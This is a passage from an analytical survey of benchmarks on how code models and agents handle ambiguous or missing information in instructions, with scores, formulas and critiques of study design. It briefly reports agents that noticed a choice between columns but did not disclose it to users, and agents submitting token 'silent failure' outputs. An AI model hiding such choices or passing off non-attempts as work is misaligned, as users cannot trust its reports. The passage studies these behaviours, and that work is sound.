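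| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 69.15 / 42.80 | −6.59 / −3.17 | −3.78 / +1.71 | −2.93 / −7.56 | −9.15 / +0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.22 / 48.05 | −4.02 / −8.78 | −2.32 / −0.37 | −7.07 / −5.98 | −11.46 / −3.98 |
| Claude 3.5 | 76.71 / 41.22 | −8.66 / −6.71 | −31.10 / +0.24 | −2.44 / −4.04 | −8.78 / −3.44 |
| GPT-4 | 72.68 / 45.24 | −8.78 / −29.14 | −3.66 / −28.65 | −6.34 / −30.12 | −12.56 / −29.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.68 / 33.90 | −1.09 / −4.27 | −1.58 / +0.04 | −4.02 / −10.12 | −4.39 / −2.31 |

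Omitting a detail did the most damage to five of the six models on HumanEval, but to none of them on BigCodeBench. Semantic ambiguity was usually the most harmful on BigCodeBench, and in the unchecked tasks it was the most harmful for all six. So Orchid's results don't show whether double meanings or missing details are more harmful in general. One possible reason for the reversal is that longer, more complicated task descriptions give a detail in more than one way, so deleting one mention loses less.

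The falls are also small compared with what guessing would produce. Let $s$ be the share of original tasks that a model solves, and let $w$ be the share of those in which the rewording leads it to a wrong reading or a wrong guess. If every such mistake fails the tests, pass@1 falls by

$$\Delta = s\,w,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\frac{\Delta}{s}.$$

For DeepSeek-V3 on HumanEval, $w$ is $4.02/81.22\approx 5\%$ for lexical ambiguity, 3% for syntactic ambiguity, 9% for semantic ambiguity and 14% for omitted details. Choosing at random between two readings would make $w$ 50% and lower the score by more than 40 points.

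DeepSeek-V3 therefore nearly always acted on the intended reading, presumably because it could infer that reading from the rest of the task. Some omitted details can't be inferred from context, such as the fact that "the product of the digits" should include only the odd digits. A model that still gets this right has probably seen the original problem, since HumanEval has been public since 2021. Such memorization would make missing details seem less harmful than they are in new tasks.

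### Two results that ambiguity doesn't explain

GPT-4 lost 28 to 31 points on the checked BigCodeBench tasks with all four types of rewording. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models with high scores on clear tasks can be fragile when requirements are ambiguous. But the other five models lost 0 to 10 points on the same tasks, and their losses clearly varied with the type of rewording. GPT-4's losses were nearly the same for a double meaning, an unclear grouping and a missing detail, which suggests a cause common to all four rewordings, such as how GPT-4 handled the prompt or how the researchers extracted its code.

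Extra attempts didn't help GPT-4 either, and with five per task it still lost 29 to 31 points. If its programs had followed different readings of a task, at least one of the five should often have followed the right one, and the gap should have narrowed. Its programs disagreed with each other more often on reworded tasks, in 31% of pairs instead of 23%, but DeepSeek-V3's disagreement rose by about as much, from 17% to 26%, and its pass@1 never fell by more than 9 points. GPT-4 could in principle have followed a wrong reading in all five programs, but it would have had to do so equally often for all four types.

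Claude 3.5 lost 31 points to syntactic ambiguity on HumanEval, but gained a fraction of a point on the checked BigCodeBench tasks and lost less than 2 on the unchecked ones. The other five models were given the same HumanEval sentences and lost at most 4 points, so the sentences can't have been especially hard to interpret. If Claude were bad at parsing ambiguous syntax, its BigCodeBench scores should have dropped too. It may have answered some of the HumanEval tasks with something other than a plain program, which would count as a failure. The raw outputs, which Yang and colleagues have published, could show whether this happened.

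These anomalies account for much of the average fall, which is taken over 72 comparisons (six models, three sets of tasks and four types of rewording). GPT-4's eight BigCodeBench results contribute 45% of the total fall. Without those eight and Claude's syntactic result on HumanEval, the average fall is about 4 points instead of 7.

### Calling everything ambiguous

Yang and colleagues also asked five of the models whether each requirement was ambiguous, without asking for any code. Claude 3.5 caught at least 94% of the ambiguous requirements in every set. However, only about 50% of the requirements it called ambiguous actually were, a measure known as *precision*, and most of the other models' precision was little better.

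That is what a model would score by always saying "ambiguous", if half the requirements were clear. With equal numbers of clear and ambiguous requirements, the share of clear ones that a model wrongly flags is

$$\frac{R\,(1-P)}{P},$$

where $R$ is the share of ambiguous requirements it catches and $P$ is its precision. Claude's figures for syntactic ambiguity on BigCodeBench, $R=0.981$ and $P=0.498$, imply that it flagged about 99% of the clear requirements too. An agent that behaved this way would ask its user for clarification before every task.

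Some of those flags may have been justified. Orchid counts an original requirement as clear because it comes from an established collection, but the reworded versions lack the worked examples that helped make it clear. The originals probably lack them too, since the reworded versions are only 1% to 3% shorter on average. Without examples, a grammatical request may not specify what to return for an empty list.

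Claude was also better at detecting that a task had a problem than at identifying what the problem was. On BigCodeBench, it offered sensible interpretations or useful questions for 61% of the semantic ambiguities but only 17% of the syntactic ones.

All six models in Orchid came out between March 2023 and January 2025, so its scores are for systems several generations old. The comparison between types may apply to current models better than the scores do, but a current model would not necessarily lose 11 points when a detail is missing.

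### When the examples give the answer

Wu and Fard ran an earlier experiment on the 164 HumanEval problems, and left the worked examples in wherever they could. In HumanEvalComm, a model could reply to each reworded problem with code or with questions. If it asked, GPT-3.5 answered on the user's behalf, with the original problem to consult, and the model then wrote its program. These are the results for ChatGPT, which at the time was also GPT-3.5:

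| Version of the problem | pass@1 | Replied without code |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.58% | not applicable |
| Inconsistent | 53.25% | 5.84% |
| Ambiguous | 33.77% | 5.84% |
| Incomplete | 27.95% | 31.68% |

In the table, the ambiguous versions lower performance nearly as much as the versions with missing information, and the problem is much harder for a model to detect. But these results may not reflect ambiguity alone. Wu and Fard also added incorrect alternatives, such as "descendingly or ascendingly", because the examples and the function's signature (its name and inputs) had kept making the meaning clear.

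The hidden tests accept only one of those orders. A program that uses the other fails because of a false statement about what the user will accept, so the 32-point fall doesn't measure how much ambiguity hurts performance. While building the set, Wu and Fard found better evidence of ambiguity's effect: many ambiguities in the wording don't change the program when a few examples are given.

The incomplete versions also differ from the originals in more than one way. In the published example, the worked examples are removed along with the detail, so a model loses the evidence it could have used to infer that detail. A fair comparison would have kept the worked examples in both versions or removed them from both. *ClarifyCoder* (Wu, Khaku and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, further blurs the distinction between the labels because its formal definitions make every incomplete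 problem ambiguous as well.

The results for the open models are less reliable than ChatGPT's because the simulated user sometimes supplied the missing information without being asked. Graduate students checked a sample by hand and found that this happened in 33% to 41% of the cases in which an open model hadn't asked for it. The figure for ChatGPT was under 1%.

Wu and Fard also built a system on top of ChatGPT that drafts a program, looks for questions to ask and then revises the draft. It asked questions on 93% of the incomplete problems and 66% of the ambiguous ones, and its pass@1 on the ambiguous ones rose to 45%. But on the original problems, pass@1 dropped from 66% to 27%, because the system often asked questions when nothing was wrong with the problem, and the scoring counted a question as a failure.

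### Newer models and missing details

Li, Wu and Chang report by far the largest falls. In ClarEval, GPT-4o solved 89.02% of problems once it had all the relevant information and 8.94% when it had to write code from the unclear versions. Pass@1 was 10.37% with missing premises, 9.76% with a missing goal and 6.71% with loose terminology. Li, Wu and Chang conclude that loose terminology is the hardest problem, but these percentages match 17, 16 and 11 solved problems out of HumanEval's 164, so the conclusion rests on a difference of five or six problems.

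The low score for loose words also seems a poor measure of misunderstanding. Most programmers told to "organize" a list by its 'id' would sort it. A failure rate of 93% suggests that the rewordings lost other things the tests depended on, such as the exact form of the input or output. Mismatched function names aren't the reason, because Li, Wu and Chang corrected them before scoring. Failure is unsurprising when the goal is missing, since a model told to "process" some integers can't infer that the user wants the sum of the even ones. GPT-4o's loss of 80 points here is much larger than GPT-4's loss of 4 to 13 points on Orchid's HumanEval tasks, mostly because these rewordings removed more information.

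ClarEval also measures how well agents ask for missing information when their instructions encourage them to ask. Over a whole conversation, an agent built on GPT-5 recovered about 95% of the missing information for all three types. Loose terminology was no harder than the other two types, and five of the eleven agents had their highest recovery rate on it. The paper's single-reply results by type aren't usable because two tables that should report different measures contain identical numbers.

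In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) made 419 problems unclear only by deleting text, leaving one to three gaps in each. Two doctoral students checked that a reader couldn't reliably fill the gaps from the remaining text. A model could ask one question at a time, and it got the deleted information if its question matched a gap.

GPT-5 solved 52.5% of the complete problems and 41.1% of the problems with gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 48.8% to 38.2%, and the drops across all the models ranged from 7.8 to 19.8 points. Scores fell this much even though the models could ask about the gaps, which most of the models rarely did. The problems had about 1.6 gaps each, but GPT-5 asked an average of 0.7 questions per problem and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.3. Turning on extended reasoning made Claude ask slightly less. When a problem had two gaps, no model asked about both more than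 8% of the time.

How often the models asked about a missing rule depended heavily on the kind of rule. Three of the models asked about every missing rule on numerical precision, such as how many decimal places to print, but no model asked about more than an eighth of the missing comparison rules, such as how to break a tie. A missing number may be easy to notice, while the possibility of a tie may not occur to anyone until two items have the same score.

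Deletion can also produce linguistic ambiguity. One of the problems asks for "the square of A + B", which could be $(A+B)^2$ or $A^2+B$. Fang and colleagues only removed text, so those words must have been in the original, where something else showed which grouping was right. The phrase was already ambiguous, but it couldn't mislead anyone until they removed that other information. Wu and Fard had the opposite difficulty, because the examples kept resolving the ambiguities they tried to insert. In both cases, an ambiguous phrase causes problems only when information is also missing.

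Some of the failures that Fang and colleagues attribute to gaps look like ordinary mistakes. After a worked example was deleted, one model returned a palindrome that wasn't the shortest possible, although the instruction still asked for "one shortest palindrome". In another case, a model started with an empty stack of cards, although the problem still specified 100 cards. Neither program belongs to the compliance set, because each violates an explicit requirement of the problem. Removing a redundant hint can evidently make a model more likely to violate the requirements that remain, and a fall in pass@1 includes that effect.

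### Cost and frequency

Even a perfect rewording experiment would measure only part of what matters to a user. Let $f_i$ be the share of real instructions that have problem $i$, and let $c_i$ be how much that problem lowers the success rate when it occurs. If each instruction has at most one problem, the overall loss is

$$\sum_i f_i\,c_i.$$

These experiments estimate $c_i$ by putting problem $i$ into every task, which sets $f_i$ to 1. Orchid has as many lexical ambiguities as omitted details because Yang and colleagues asked for one of each per task, so its counts don't show how often programmers produce either.

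The order of these defects by total harm could easily reverse, depending on how often each occurs in real requests. On HumanEval, an omitted detail lowered DeepSeek-V3's score by 11.46 points and a lexical ambiguity lowered it by 4.02. Lexical ambiguities would therefore do slightly more harm overall if they were three times as common as omissions. On BigCodeBench, a lexical ambiguity lowered the score by 8.78 points and an omission by 3.98, so omissions would have to be more than twice as common to do equal harm.

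These experiments also measure the harm from unclear instructions only on small tasks, each a single function or a short program, so a wrong choice spoils only that code. The model usually has no project files to search for a missing detail, and there are no later steps for an early wrong guess to affect.

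## Experiments that remove information from long tasks

Researchers have tested how much missing information harms agents' performance on long tasks. They take tasks that agents can already complete, remove information from the instructions and run the agents again, often with a simulated user to answer questions.

### Making a gap on purpose

Pu and colleagues made the 285 underspecified tasks in LHAW from three existing collections. TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software firm, SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real software projects, and MCP-Atlas tests whether an agent can choose and operate the right tools. They kept only tasks on which agents did reasonably well with the full instruction, because if an agent would have failed anyway, its failure can't be attributed to a missing detail.

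The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model reads the full instruction and marks its *segments*, the smallest pieces of information that someone could take out, such as a file name or a time limit.
2. The model scores each segment for *criticality* (would the task fail if the agent used a wrong value?) and *guessability* (could the agent recover the right value?). Each score is 0, 0.5 or 1.
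3. The model removes one or two segments and tidies up the grammar.
4. Agents attempt each shortened task several times.
5. Pu and colleagues sort the tasks by how the attempts ended.

The two scores combine into a priority for removal:

$$\text{priority}=\text{criticality}\times(1-\text{guessability}).$$

One of the office tasks is to work out a payroll from an attendance file and save it in a new spreadsheet. The agent can't guess the new spreadsheet's name, and a wrong name would fail the task, so the name's priority is $1\times(1-0)=1$. The attendance file's name matters just as much, but the agent might find the file by listing the folder, so that name's priority is $1\times(1-0.5)=0.5$. A detail that the instruction repeats elsewhere scores $1\times(1-1)=0$. LHAW therefore favours removing details that agents can't work out for themselves, and shows less about what happens when a user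 forgets a detail at random.

In the last step, a task is classified as *outcome-critical* if every attempt fails, *divergent* if some attempts succeed but not all attempts end in the same state, and *benign* if every attempt reaches the same successful result. Of the 285 tasks, 121 are outcome-critical, 94 are divergent and 70 are benign.

Pu and colleagues chose those proportions. For MCP-Atlas, they generated 666 shortened tasks and drew 100 of them to get 50 outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 20 benign. For TheAgentCompany, the procedure produced 146 outcome-critical, 54 divergent and 15 benign tasks, and they reduced the first two groups to 40 and 30.

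### What the agents lose

On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100% of the tasks with full instructions, 47% with information missing, and 78% when it could ask a simulated user about the gaps. These are pass@3 scores, so a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. The results by class show where the 47% comes from:

| Class | Tasks | Full instruction | Information missing | Missing, but can ask |
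|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | 50 | 100% | 14% | 70% |
| Divergent | 30 | 100% | 73% | 77% |
| Benign | 20 | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The overall score is the average of the three classes, weighted by their sizes:

$$0.5\times 14+0.3\times 73+0.2\times 90\approx 47.$$

The same class scores would average about 34% with the mixture that the procedure produced for TheAgentCompany before any trimming (68%, 25% and 7%), and about 61% with the mixture Pu and colleagues used for SWE-Bench Pro (31%, 34% and 35%). The fall from 100% to 47% shows that missing information can make agents fail a long task, but the size of the fall depends on how many harmful gaps the designers included. The low score on outcome-critical tasks is also expected, because tasks were put in that class when agents failed them.

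The 100% also comes from how the tasks were selected. Pu and colleagues kept an MCP-Atlas task only if Opus 4.5 and two other models had each solved it at least once in three attempts. They applied the same rule with three models on SWE-Bench Pro, where those models' reported baseline scores on the full instructions were 88% to 96%. So a few points of the fall may be variation between runs.

The type of missing information made less difference than one might expect:

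| What is missing | Tasks | Opus 4.5 without asking | With asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 52 | 42.3% | 73.1% |
| Constraint | 49 | 36.7% | 77.5% |
| Input | 49 | 40.8% | 83.7% |
| Context | 12 | 91.7% | 91.7% |

The percentages imply these group sizes, which add up to the 162 gaps Pu and colleagues count. The groups overlap because 62 of the 100 tasks had two gaps. The first three scores correspond to 22, 18 and 20 solved tasks, which are too close to rank. Only 12 tasks were missing context, so a few more failures would change the impression that missing context is harmless.

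On SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, removing part of the goal hurt performance most for all four models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, solved 64.3% of the tasks that lacked part of the goal and 91.3% of those that lacked an input. A coding agent can often find an unnamed file by searching the project, but the project may not show what the user wanted to change.

The number of gaps had a more consistent effect. On MCP-Atlas, when Opus 4.5 could not ask questions, it solved 60.5% of the tasks with one gap and 38.7% of those with two. When it could ask, it solved 73.7% and 80.6%, so the second gap no longer lowered its score.

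### Vague phrases and identical-looking columns

All the released LHAW tasks use deletion, but Pu and colleagues also tried replacing details with vague phrases. In the spreadsheet task with the sky-blue header cells, the version with the detail deleted asks the agent only to change the background colour, while the vague version asks for "a specific shade of blue". On tasks from TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Flash had a pass@3 of 29.6% after deletion and 19.2% after vague rewording.

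Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase like "the file" encourages an agent to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas a deletion may leave a gap that it notices. The example supports this. Deleting "horizontally centered" left an instruction to make sure that all cell values "are in their cells", which might make a careful reader suspicious, while the vague version, "centered in their cells", reads normally. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison involves only one model and doesn't show what the agent noticed.

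A vague phrase can also introduce linguistic ambiguity. For example, "the file" has five possible referents if a folder contains five files. Apart from such cases, LHAW contains little evidence about double meanings. Pu and colleagues state that they cover only underspecification and exclude *semantic ambiguity*, their term for requests with several valid interpretations. We therefore can't tell from the fall to 47% whether double meanings would do more or less harm than underspecification.

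*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing linguistic ambiguity in long tasks. Agents had up to two hours to build a program that predicts one column of a table from the others. In one task, about bicycle hire, the original instruction was to predict "count", the name of a column. Stoisser and colleagues renamed that column `val_1`, added a decoy called `val_2`, and changed the instruction to "predict value". They gave the decoy the same distribution of values as the real column and tried to make it about as easy to predict.

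They call this underspecification, but it is referential ambiguity by the definitions used here, because "value" now refers to either of two columns and each choice makes the instruction a different request. On 51 such tasks, the five agents predicted the wrong column in 39% to 63% of runs. In their final answers, the agents almost never told the user that there had been a choice, even when they had mentioned it in their working notes.

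This is far worse than in Orchid's short programming tasks, where DeepSeek-V3 seldom acted on a wrong reading, probably because Orchid's rewordings left other clues to the intended meaning in the context, whereas Stoisser and colleagues tried to remove them all. When the agents could ask one question of up to 50 words, they chose the wrong column in only 2% to 24% of runs. GPT-5.4's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.61 with the original instructions, 0.32 with the ambiguous ones, and 0.52 when it could ask a question about the ambiguous ones.

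A second set of 61 tasks leaves out how the user will measure success. For example, an agent looking for cacti in aerial photographs is no longer told whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no answers. This is task underspecification, since the instruction has one reading but lacks a quality standard. Average scores on these tasks fell by only 0.04 to 0.09.

These results don't show that linguistic ambiguity is the more harmful problem. Stoisser and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets, because they come from different collections with different scoring. The kinds of mistake also differ. Predicting the wrong column usually ruins the result, while a program built for the wrong measure of success may still do fairly well on the right one.

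Stoisser and colleagues also report "silent failure" in 16% to 62% of runs on the second set. In many of these runs, the model submitted something that made no real attempt at a solution, such as a constant prediction. GPT-5.4 Nano did this in 49% of runs when it didn't know the measure and in 46% when it could ask, so the missing measure can't be the main reason. Programs built for the wrong measure are better evidence of the effect of withholding it. They fell from 5–18% of runs to at most 3% when models could ask.

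### Gaps that appear only during the work

LHAW removes information from the task instructions. In HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues also altered the databases and program code that the agent works with. In each of 300 tasks, they withheld or obscured three to five pieces of information that the agent needs, called *blockers*. Half of the tasks ask for a database query and half for a change to software.

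Missing information makes up 42% of the 1,131 blockers, and ambiguous requests make up 36%. Annotators planted these blockers, so the shares don't show that users omit information more often than they write ambiguously. The shares also differ between the two halves of the collection, with contradictions making up 31% of the software blockers and 13% of the database ones.

The agent can't find a blocker's answer in the project or guess it from common practice, and one answer never gives away another. Trinh and colleagues accepted a task only if agents with nobody to ask solved it at most 5% of the time. They also required at least one model to come close to 90% when it had all the answers. Near-total failure without help is therefore built in, and the interesting result is how well agents do when help is available:

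| Model | Queries, all answers given | Queries, can ask | Software, all answers given | Software, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

These are also pass@3 scores. Newer models have already produced different results on the software tasks, where GPT-5.5 solves 32% when it can ask questions.

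Scores this low don't mean that agents miss nearly every blocker. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61.2% of the blockers in the database tasks, but an agent has to resolve all of a task's blockers to pass. If each of four blockers had an independent 61.2% chance, a single attempt would resolve all four with probability $0.612^4\approx 14\%$. At least one of three independent attempts would do so with probability

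$$1-(1-0.14)^3\approx 36\%,$$

which is close to the observed 39.3%. The same calculation for software, with 34.6% of blockers resolved and about 3.55 per task, gives 7%, against an observed 9.4%. Blockers and attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, but the calculation shows how an agent that handles most individual gaps can still fail most tasks that contain several.

An agent could resolve more blockers by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues use a score that penalises useless questions. *Precision* is the share of the agent's questions that are about a blocker, and *recall* is the share of blockers that its questions resolve. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

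$$\text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which resolve a blocker each. Its recall is $4/5=80\%$, its precision is $4/50=8\%$, and its Ask-F1 is

$$\frac{2\times 0.08\times 0.8}{0.08+0.8}\approx 14.5\%.$$

An agent that resolved the same four blockers with five questions would score 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.5% on database tasks and 29.9% on software tasks. Ask-F1 weights all blockers equally and all wasted questions equally, but real users may find some blockers more important and some wasted questions more annoying than others.

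In a further test, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks and the ability to ask questions, but no access to the database or the accompanying business information. The share of blockers it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. So the agent can't identify most of these gaps just by reading the instruction carefully. "Dominance rating", for example, seems clear until the agent opens the table and finds several columns that fit it. The drop in resolved blockers was smallest for contradictions, which often appear in the instruction itself.

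The test may exaggerate the effect somewhat, because the simulated user rejects questions that are too broad, and an agent that can't see the columns has trouble asking narrow ones. Still, the result makes it doubtful that an agent could avoid most problems by asking all its questions before starting. It also means that someone who judges instructions by their wording alone will miss many ambiguities and omissions, because both can depend on what is in the database.

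Trinh and colleagues report how many blockers of each type HiL-Bench contains, but not pass rates by type, so their results don't show which type causes more failures. Such rates would be hard to interpret, because if an agent fails a task that contains an ambiguous request, a missing value and a contradiction, any of the three could be responsible.

### Noticing that something is missing

Asking helps an agent only if it realises that it should ask. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability separately from the ability to benefit from asking. GPT-4o wrote a short summary of each of 500 well-specified reports of software problems, leaving out much of the detail. Agents worked from the full report, the summary alone, or the summary with a simulated user who had the full report.

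When the prompt required agents to ask questions, they solved up to 74% more problems than with the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got with full reports. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which a real user might not. But Sonnet 4 obtained this information in only 12% of cases, so that knowledge can't explain much of the improvement.

The agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave them a mixture of full reports and summaries and told them they could ask if anything was unclear. Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions on 44% of the summaries and asked unnecessary ones on 8% of the full reports. A prompt that described questions as critical to success reduced these errors to 18% and 3%. With the same prompt, Llama 3.1 asked questions on 93% of the full reports, while Qwen 3 Coder never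 asked any under any prompt.

The summaries should have been easy to recognise because they were much less detailed than the full reports. Real reports that lack information tend to contain more code, error messages and file names than GPT-4o's summaries did. An agent might therefore find it harder to notice that a real report lacks information, but it would also have more clues for filling the gap.

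Agents may notice two possible referents more easily than a missing requirement. In the tasks by Stoisser and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 94% of the ambiguous columns and none of the clear ones, even with a prompt that discouraged questions. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4 never asked about the missing measure of success. An agent that opens the table can see two columns that fit "value", but nothing in the data shows that a requirement is missing. The comparison is only suggestive because both the models and the collections differ.

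How often agents ask questions also depends on what they are told about the user. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was present and waiting to answer, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Over 300 attempts, it asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. Asking raised its average progress through the tasks by 25.6 points with the waiting user and by 16.7 points with the executive. Even LHAW's standard prompt told agents with access to a user that the task might be missing critical information, a warning that most real requests don't include.

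### Whether the answer comes in time

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an answer loses its value. On 84 LHAW tasks, they prevented agents from asking questions and instead sent the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the agent normally took with a full instruction.

They expected the value of an answer to depend on how much work the agent had already based on a guess. Let $V(t)$ be the improvement from an answer at time $t$, and $C(t)$ the share of actions so far that depend on the missing information. If the agent can't undo those actions, then

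$$V(t)\le V(0)\,(1-C(t)).$$

If knowing the goal from the start would raise the success rate by 40 points, and half the actions so far depend on the goal, learning it now can add at most 20 points. A missing goal should affect nearly every action from the beginning, while a missing input should affect only the steps that use it.

The table gives pass@3 for the two types of information in two collections, with the number of task-and-model pairs in brackets.

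| | Full instruction | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas (18) | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas (28) | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro (21) | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro (24) | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

On MCP-Atlas, an early message about the goal was nearly as good as a full instruction, and one that arrived 70% of the way through a task was useless. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" means the first or second action. The result supports asking about the goal before starting work, but it rests on 18 task-model pairs, so the fall from 78% to 50% is a difference of five successes.

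Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs keeps its value until about halfway through a task. But on MCP-Atlas, a message 30% or 50% of the way through was only 3 points better than no message, a difference of about one success in 28. They also state that an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. Their SWE-Bench Pro results contradict this, since every type of late answer gave a better score than no answer.

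One possible reason is that an agent can rewrite code before submitting it, so its early actions are easier to undo than the formula assumes. Another is that some SWE-Bench Pro tasks normally took a single action, so all five messages arrived at the same moment, which makes late answers look better than they are. In the third collection, TheAgentCompany, success rates were too low to show a clear pattern.

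When agents could decide for themselves whether to ask for clarification, they asked late or not at all. Each model ran 100 sessions on tasks from TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, on average about halfway through the work. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in only 3%, so asking more often did not guarantee a better result.

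### Using the answers

Even an agent that asks in time may not make good use of what it learns. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ICAE-Bench* with 480 tasks that each require an agent to build a whole software project. They took existing projects in 12 programming languages and wrote a detailed specification of each. The agent received a short, vague version averaging 276 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 6,764 for the full one. It could then ask a simulated user up to 16 questions.

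The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 38.2% of the test cases. GPT-5.5 passed 37.2%, although it uncovered more of the hidden requirements by asking questions (73.7%, compared with 69.6% for Opus 4.8). In a separate experiment on 50 of the smaller projects, Peng and colleagues added all the answers that the simulated user could give to the vague request before the agent started. Four of the six models still did worse than with the original specification.

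That comparison changes how the agent receives the requirements much more than it changes the requirements themselves. A specification groups related requirements, while the answers arrive as separate facts, so some of the loss probably comes from having to organise them. Another result suggests that the form of the information matters. GLM-5.1 passed 37.4% of the test cases when it could obtain worked examples only by asking for them, and 61.8% when the same examples were in its workspace as files it could run, even though its questions uncovered slightly fewer requirements in the second case.

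Letting the agent ask more questions didn't reliably help. GLM-5.1 passed 22.9% of the cases with a limit of 8 questions, 37.4% with 16 and 34.4% with 24. The last difference is small, but there is no sign that the agent needed more than 16 questions. Some of the failures in such a large project are also ordinary programming mistakes, which an agent could make even with a perfect specification, so low scores on ICAE-Bench overstate the harm from vague requests.

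### A user who knows every answer

All these experiments depend on a simulated user or on messages that serve the same purpose. In LHAW, a language model plays the user and is given the original instruction. The simulated user in HiL-Bench returns a prepared answer if the question is about a blocker, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The other simulated users also have the missing information and give it truthfully.

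This makes the experiments easier to interpret, because a failure can't be the user's fault. But it restricts them to cases where somebody has already decided the answer and can state it. If a director has never thought about how many unchecked accounts are acceptable, no earlier version of the email contains the answer. These simulated users also can't reveal requirements that the real user doesn't know about.

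Real users take time to reply, misremember, change their minds and get tired of questions. Stoisser and colleagues say they use their simulated user to test whether the missing information is enough to repair the result, not to estimate how agents would do in practice. They add that limiting the agent to one question may instead understate how well agents would do, since a longer conversation might recover more. Real users can also volunteer information or stop an agent when they see it going wrong, which these simulated users don't do.

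The prepared answers are also exact by design, so an agent that asks the right question rarely has to work out what the reply means. A real user might answer "the April one" when the folder contains two files from April.

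## Tests of whether agents work out unstated requirements

The owner of the online shop doesn't know that the payment-retry module would cause double charges, so an agent working on the module couldn't find this out by asking. The agent has to work out from the shop's request logs that the shop must charge each order only once.

### Requirements the user doesn't know about

Liu and colleagues built TiGanEval, a set of 64 tasks, to measure how well agents work out unstated requirements. Forty of the tasks are software engineering and 24 are research, such as designing a machine learning experiment. Each has five requirements, all of which an agent could work out from the project itself. An agent *succeeds* only if it meets all five, and its *score* is the share it meets.

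In one of the software tasks, the owner wants a nightly check that a company's services still match their declared settings. The owner explains that settings sometimes arrive in a different order and that this shouldn't count as a change, which covers one requirement. The owner doesn't mention that a problem lasting several nights should stay a single log entry, or that a problem that clears up and later returns should get a new one. The other two requirements concern which services to include in the compliance figure and what should disappear when someone deletes a declaration. Records of earlier runs and the project's documentation show what the owner left out.

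Each model attempted the tasks in three conditions:

- In the *literal* condition, the agent gets the owner's incomplete message and a prompt that tells it to treat the owner's requests as the complete specification and infer nothing more.
- In the *partial* condition, it gets the same message, but the prompt describes the message as evidence from someone who may be wrong about causes, and tells the agent to inspect the project.
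- In the *full* condition, it gets the prompt from the partial condition and a message that states all five requirements.

The difference between full and partial shows the effect of leaving requirements out, and the difference between partial and literal shows the effect of telling the agent to look for them.

Liu and colleagues tested three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, five large models from Chinese companies and four small open models. The eight large models' success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial message than with the full one. GPT-5.6-Sol, for example, fell from 64.1% to 10.9%. The table gives success rates for four of the eight, separately for software and research. "Four tries" means the agent could submit its work up to four times and hear from the owner after each failure.

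| Model | Software: full | Partial | Partial, four tries | Research: full | Partial | Partial, four tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 82.5% | 17.5% | 47.5% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.0% | 30.0% | 82.5% | 50.0% | 8.3% | 20.8% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 95.0% | 40.0% | 82.5% | 58.3% | 8.3% | 29.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.0% | 15.0% | 47.5% | 58.3% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Average of all eight | 89.1% | 22.8% | 61.3% | 49.0% | 3.1% | 11.5% |

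The size of the fall depends on how the tasks were made, as it did in LHAW. The owner's first message covers none of the five requirements in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%, an average of about 0.72. The system that generated the tasks also had to confirm that a program that followed the message literally would fail. So the fall doesn't measure how much an ordinary user's omissions would lower performance.

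The scores are more informative, and they make the agents look better. GPT-5.6-Sol met 48.8% of the requirements in the partial condition, or 2.44 per task. Even if it met every requirement that the message covered, the share of the others that it met was at least

$$\frac{2.44-0.72}{5-0.72}\approx 40\%.$$

For MiMo-v2.6-Pro, the same calculation gives 64%. These agents worked out a good deal of what the owner hadn't told them, but they usually missed something, and one miss is enough to fail a task. That scoring is right for the shop if the miss is a double charge, but too harsh if the missed requirement is minor.

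Agents may also do better in the partial condition than they would with real users, because the prompt includes a warning that the owner may be wrong, and few real users would write that about themselves.

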